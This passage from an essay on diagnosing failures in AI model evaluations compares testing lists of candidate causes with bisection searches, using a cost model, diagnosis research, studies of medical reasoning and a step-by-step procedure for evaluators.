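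Models also seemed to do worse without a clear measure of success. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. But hiding the scoring method is closer to the conditions of investigating a strange failure, where no score rises as the investigator gets closer to the cause.

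A good procedure can compensate for some of these habits. CHIVE sets the number of responses in advance, measures every experiment with the same question, and has a separate judge check whether the edits isolate the supposed cause. Because the results come from rerunning the model, they are valid even if the investigator isn't very capable. Karvonen and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B could also complete investigations successfully, at less than a tenth of Opus's cost.

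A model has no obvious advantage in investigating itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The training improved the predictions, but the researchers found no sign that a model could draw on private knowledge of itself.

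People were most useful at the start of CHIVE's process, where deciding which behaviours to investigate took more manual work than any other part. When given only written criteria, the screening model kept selecting dull and repetitive cases, so the researchers repeatedly reviewed its selections and assembled 185 examples to guide it. Someone also has to decide what a model should have done, which an agent can't determine by running more experiments.

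## When a list of candidate causes costs less than a search

An investigator who wants to know why a model failed can test a few likely causes first or go straight to narrowing down where the failure occurs. Which takes less work depends on how good the list of causes is and how long the search would take. A short calculation illustrates the tradeoff, but its probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI evaluations.

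### A simple cost model

An investigator has *k* candidate causes and tests them one at a time. Each test takes one unit of effort, such as an hour of work or a batch of reruns. The failure has a single cause, and candidate *i* is that cause with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. These probabilities add up to the list's **coverage**, *c*, the probability that the list contains the true cause. If the tests rule out every candidate, the investigator searches for the fault's location. The search takes as much effort as *S* tests and always succeeds.

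If the first candidate is right, the investigator pays for one test, if the second is right, for two, and so on. With probability 1 − *c* none is right, and the investigator pays for all *k* tests and then for the search. The average cost is therefore

Σ *i*·*p*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *c*)(*k* + *S*)

Going straight to the search costs *S*. The list is cheaper when the expression above is less than *S*, which rearranges to

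*S* > [Σ *i*·*p*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *c*)*k*] / *c*

The part in square brackets is the average number of candidates tested. Testing them avoids a search only when the list contains the cause, which happens in a fraction *c* of cases, so the average saving is *cS*. Using the list is worthwhile when that saving exceeds the effort of running the tests.

| Probabilities of the candidates | Coverage | Average number tested | The list is cheaper if a search takes more than |
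|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.9 | 12.7 tests |
| 0.30, 0.15 | 0.45 | 1.7 | 3.8 tests |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.3 | 2.9 tests |

Bisection needs about 12.7 tests for a history of 6,500 changes. Someone who has a version that worked and a shorter history than that is better off bisecting than using the first list. Bisection takes fewer tests than the second list only for histories of up to about 14 changes.

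The first two coverages roughly match what unaided programmers reached in the 2020 experiment before and after reading the code. Those programmers averaged fewer than two hypotheses each at both stages, so their real thresholds would be somewhat lower.

An investigator can also test only part of a list. If a search takes 13 tests, testing the whole first list before searching takes an average of 12.95 tests in total, so it is barely worthwhile. Testing only the first candidate before searching takes an average of 12.7. Once the first candidate has failed, the second has a 5.6% chance of being right, so testing it adds one test and saves only about 0.7 on average. As a rough rule, the next candidate is worth testing if its current chance of being right, multiplied by *S*, is more than 1.

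When some candidate causes take longer to check than others, the fastest order on average starts with the highest ratio of probability to checking time. A 10% candidate that takes a minute to check should come before a 40% candidate that takes an hour.

### Choosing the next test

Testing causes and searching for places can follow the same rule, although they are rivals in the model. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that diagnoses faulty circuits by choosing which measurement to take next. One example is a chain of four inverters, components that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The input is 1, so the output should be 1, but it is 0. If all four inverters are equally likely to be broken, the best place to measure is the middle of the chain, which is bisection. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others,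 the best place is immediately after it, which amounts to testing the most likely cause first.

In both cases the program picks the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

which is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty that a perfect halving removes. Assuming a single fault, four equally likely inverters start at 2 bits. Measuring in the middle leaves 1 bit, while measuring after the first inverter leaves 1.19 on average. With the unreliable first inverter, the order reverses: measuring after it leaves 0.86 bits and measuring in the middle leaves 0.91.

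This explains much of the difference between the lists in the table. A conclusive test of a candidate with a 40% chance of being the cause removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly as much as a bisection step. Testing a 10% candidate removes 0.47 bits, about half as much for the same effort.

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, had urged scientists to work in much the same way, without the probabilities. They would devise alternative hypotheses, design an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude one or more of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with whatever remained. Platt, a biophysicist, compared this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at each fork, and said there was no faster way to explore the unknown. In his account of a 1958 conference, the physicist Leo Szilard similarly argued that there were only about five possible ways for cells to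 make proteins, "not 50", and that a few experiments would distinguish them.

Platt cites successful scientists and fast-moving fields as evidence, but doesn't count the people who used the method and made no progress. The logic is sound, but it has the same weak point as the cost model, since excluding four out of five explanations establishes the fifth only if the list was complete.

### Relaxing the assumptions

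Noisy results hurt both approaches. If every test needs ten runs instead of one, the list and the search both take ten times as many runs and the threshold stays the same, but errors change the balance. Suppose a test recognises the true cause only 80% of the time. The second list's effective coverage then falls from 0.45 to 0.36, and its threshold rises from 3.8 to 4.9 if the search remains perfectly reliable. The search is unlikely to be that reliable, because if each halving is right 95% of the time, ten in a row are all right only 60% of the time. Noise therefore favours the approach that depends on fewer tests, which is the list when the alternative is a long search.

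Noise also makes it riskier to accept an unlikely candidate after one test. Suppose the same test wrongly confirms a false cause 5% of the time. A candidate with a 40% chance of being the cause rises to 91% after passing the test, but one that starts at 10% rises only to 64%. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a mistake would have serious consequences. By that standard, the unlikely candidate needs a second, independent test, and passing it would raise the probability to 97%.

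Their program assumed that a measured value stays the same, which excludes faults that come and go. In *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu later extended the approach to such faults in printers and manufacturing lines, where parts can also fail in combination.

When a failure has several causes, the investigator can no longer stop after confirming the first one. If *c* now means the chance that the list contains every cause, the investigator always runs all *k* tests, and the threshold becomes *k*/*c*, or 13.3, 4.4 and 5.0 tests for the three lists. The threshold rises most for the longest list, because stopping early had saved the most tests there.

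Multiple causes also make a search harder. A circuit with five components has 32 possible combinations of working and broken parts, and each further component doubles the number. Bisection may find one cause and miss the others. The list is probably the better choice when a failure has several causes, provided that the investigator finishes it. On CORE-Bench, for example, someone who stopped after replacing the scaffold would have kept a faulty grader. If the causes produce the failure only in combination, or if each can sustain it alone, the investigator has to test combinations, and four candidates already make six pairs.

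The American geologist Chamberlin argued in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890) that people tend to stop looking as soon as they find one real cause, even a minor one. He used the basins of the Great Lakes as an example. Some geologists thought rivers had carved them, others that glaciers had dug them out, and others that the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin argued that all three had played a part and that the task was to measure how much each had contributed.

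If the fault has no single location, the case for using a list of candidate causes instead of a search is much stronger. A search that takes 4 tests and succeeds half the time needs 8 tests per success on average, twice the number in the model. When a behaviour comes from training, a search may find the update that introduced it but be no help after that. Testing candidate causes can still show what triggers the behaviour, even when nobody can identify a faulty part.

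**If a location narrows the list**, the best plan is to combine searching with testing candidates. Suppose a full search would take 10 tests, and the first two narrow the location enough to replace the first list in the table with the second. Reading the code improved the programmers' hypotheses by about that much in 2020. The investigator can then test the two better candidates and, if both fail, finish the remaining 8 tests of the search.

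| Plan | Average cost in tests |
|---|---|
| Search only | 10 |
| Test the first list, then search | 10.4 |
| Take two search steps, test the second list, then finish the search | 8.1 |

The mixed plan takes the least effort because its first two steps shorten the search and also improve the list of candidate causes. In work by Shi and colleagues, bug-repairing agents also did best on three of four sets when they had both the bug's location and its cause.

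### When the true cause is missing

All these sums depend on coverage, which investigators can easily misjudge. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which people saw a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. One group saw six kinds of problem and a category for everything else, to which they assigned 7.8% of failures. Another group saw the same diagram with three of the six removed. Their "other" category should have risen to 46.8% to include the missing problems, but it only doubled. They treated a list that covered about half of the failures as if it covered more than four-fifths. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

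(The 46.8% comes from the first group's estimates, not from repair records. It is a good test of whether people notice what is missing, which doesn't require the estimates to be accurate.)

Medicine provides the best evidence on how an incomplete list affects diagnosis. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber et al., 2021), 90 medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses and knew that the right one might be missing. The list contained it for half of their cases. Another group had to write down and rank their own candidates, and a control group just gave a diagnosis.

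| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Average time | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied list with the true cause | 75% | 3:52 | 73 |
| Supplied list without it | 43% | 4:20 | 68 |
| Own written list | 53% | 3:28 | 65 |
| No list | 49% | 2:59 | 59 |

Students given the incomplete list took more than a minute longer per case and were more confident, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy fell from 49% to 43%, a drop that could easily be chance. If we take the percentages at face value, a supplied list would improve accuracy if it contained the true cause at least 19% of the time. To beat a list the students wrote themselves, it would need to contain the true cause about 31% of the time.

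This experiment also compared people who had to write hypotheses with people who worked as they liked, which the 2020 debugging study did not do. Writing hypotheses made little difference. The students' own lists contained the right diagnosis in 69% of cases, but they settled on it in only 53%, so much of the difficulty lay in choosing between candidates. Diagnosing simulated patients differs from debugging, in particular because the students could order tests but couldn't try a treatment to see whether it worked.

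A common remedy is to add "none of these" to the list. The people in the car study had such a category and still underestimated its probability, so an investigator would do better to estimate it from past cases, by counting how often the first list missed the cause. Another remedy is to start from a description of how each component should behave. De Kleer and Williams' program looks for components whose behaviour conflicts with that description, so it doesn't need a list of the ways they can break. Evaluators can describe how a grader should behave, but they can't do the same for most of what happens inside a trained model.

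### Attachment to the first idea

Chamberlin thought the main danger was that people grow fond of their own explanations, as a parent does of a child. They notice the facts that suit the explanation and neglect the rest, until a guess becomes what Chamberlin called a ruling theory. The remedy was to consider several hypotheses so as to have no favourite. By this argument, the list should be longer than the cost model would recommend, because the extra candidates protect the investigator's judgement even if they rarely turn out to be right.

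Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, measured something close to this effect. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students twelve written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail, such as prostate cancer treated five years earlier in a man with liver disease. Average accuracy was 0.27 without such a detail, 0.17 when it came at the end, and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. Students also read cases with an early misleading detail about 11% faster per word than cases with none, which suggests that they had partly stopped looking. A late one did not significantly change reading time.

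The instructions may have exaggerated the effect, because they told students to work quickly and said that "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students may have read on only to confirm their first idea, which would also save time. Programmers show the same tendency. Four novices in Vessey's study were too sure of an early guess to study the program.

The case for Chamberlin's remedy is mostly theoretical. Platt thought that several hypotheses turn a conflict between people into one between ideas, and *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects the method to the modern debate between null hypothesis testing and model selection, which compares several models. But the students who wrote out alternatives in Kämmer and colleagues' study gained almost nothing. Al Essa and colleagues think knowledge matters more, and cite their earlier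 results that doctors resist misleading details when they know which findings distinguish similar diseases. An evaluator can apply this by writing down, for each candidate cause, a result that would distinguish it from its closest rival. The critic and the author in the dispute over o3 did this when they settled on tests for which their explanations predicted different results.

### Plausible stories that nobody tests

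An investigator can also accept a candidate cause because it sounds right. Ma and colleagues had a model explain failed runs from their transcripts, and reruns could confirm or refute only 30% to 60% of the explanations, depending on how hard the tasks were. The developers in Alaboudi and LaToza's study did test their ideas. One had blamed a build error on the way the program printed text, but ruled that out by replacing the code with a simple print statement.

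Feeling sure of an answer doesn't replace testing it. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Experts were overconfident too. Seven well-known engineers each predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way, and each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

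Platt recommends asking what experiment could disprove an explanation. He describes a chemist who explains to a class why one chemical bond is longer than another, learns from a student that it is shorter, and explains that just as easily. An evaluator does the same by attributing a low score to a model being "overcautious" when they would have attributed a high score to it being "careful". The evaluator can prevent this by writing down the predicted result before running the test. Platt also recommends spending half an hour to an hour a day with a permanent notebook, writing out the alternative explanations and the experiments to test them.

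### An order of work for evaluators

The following sequence of steps combines the two approaches, though no study has tested it as a whole. It is illustrated here with the invented case from the start, in which a new model solves 30 of 100 programming tasks and its predecessor solved 60.

1. **Check that there is something to explain.** Rerun both models in today's set-up, several times if the budget allows. If the predecessor now scores 30 as well, the environment has probably changed, and the new model may be no worse at all.
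2. **Test the parts that have a clear standard.** Put known correct solutions through the scaffold and the grader. This takes little time, and one failure narrows the search to a few files. A pass doesn't clear the grader completely, because it may still reject a correct answer in an unusual form.
3. **Read failed transcripts before explaining them.** Chamberlin's advice was "First full facts, then interpretations." Twenty transcripts chosen at random are safer than the two most striking ones, for the reason that Al Essa's students illustrate.
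4. **Write the list.** Give each candidate a rough probability, and include one for causes that nobody has thought of. In the invented case, the list might give 0.4 to unreadable file edits, 0.2 to unexpected file names, 0.1 to leftover solutions that have since disappeared, 0.1 to the model's training and 0.2 to everything else.
5. **Estimate the cost of a search.** If there is a version of the scaffold that works with the new model and only six changes since then, bisection takes about three tests. That is close to the threshold for this list, so either approach is reasonable. If no version ever worked with the new model, the list comes first.
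6. **Run the test that divides the candidates best for its price.** Here that is probably to check whether the model's edits reached the files, which existing transcripts may already show. A test that needs new runs should have enough of them to detect the predicted change.
7. **Measure how much the confirmed cause explains.** If a scaffold that reads the new edits raises the score from 30 to 50, ten tasks are still missing and the investigation continues. Restoring the old code should bring the score back down. If it doesn't, something else caused the improvement.
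8. **Return to the search when the list runs out.** Swap whole parts, such as the scaffold or the company serving the model, and write a new list for whichever part makes a difference. If none does, compare earlier versions of the model.

It also helps to record each list with the cause that was eventually found. After a few dozen investigations, an evaluation team could replace the invented coverage values in the formula with a measured one.
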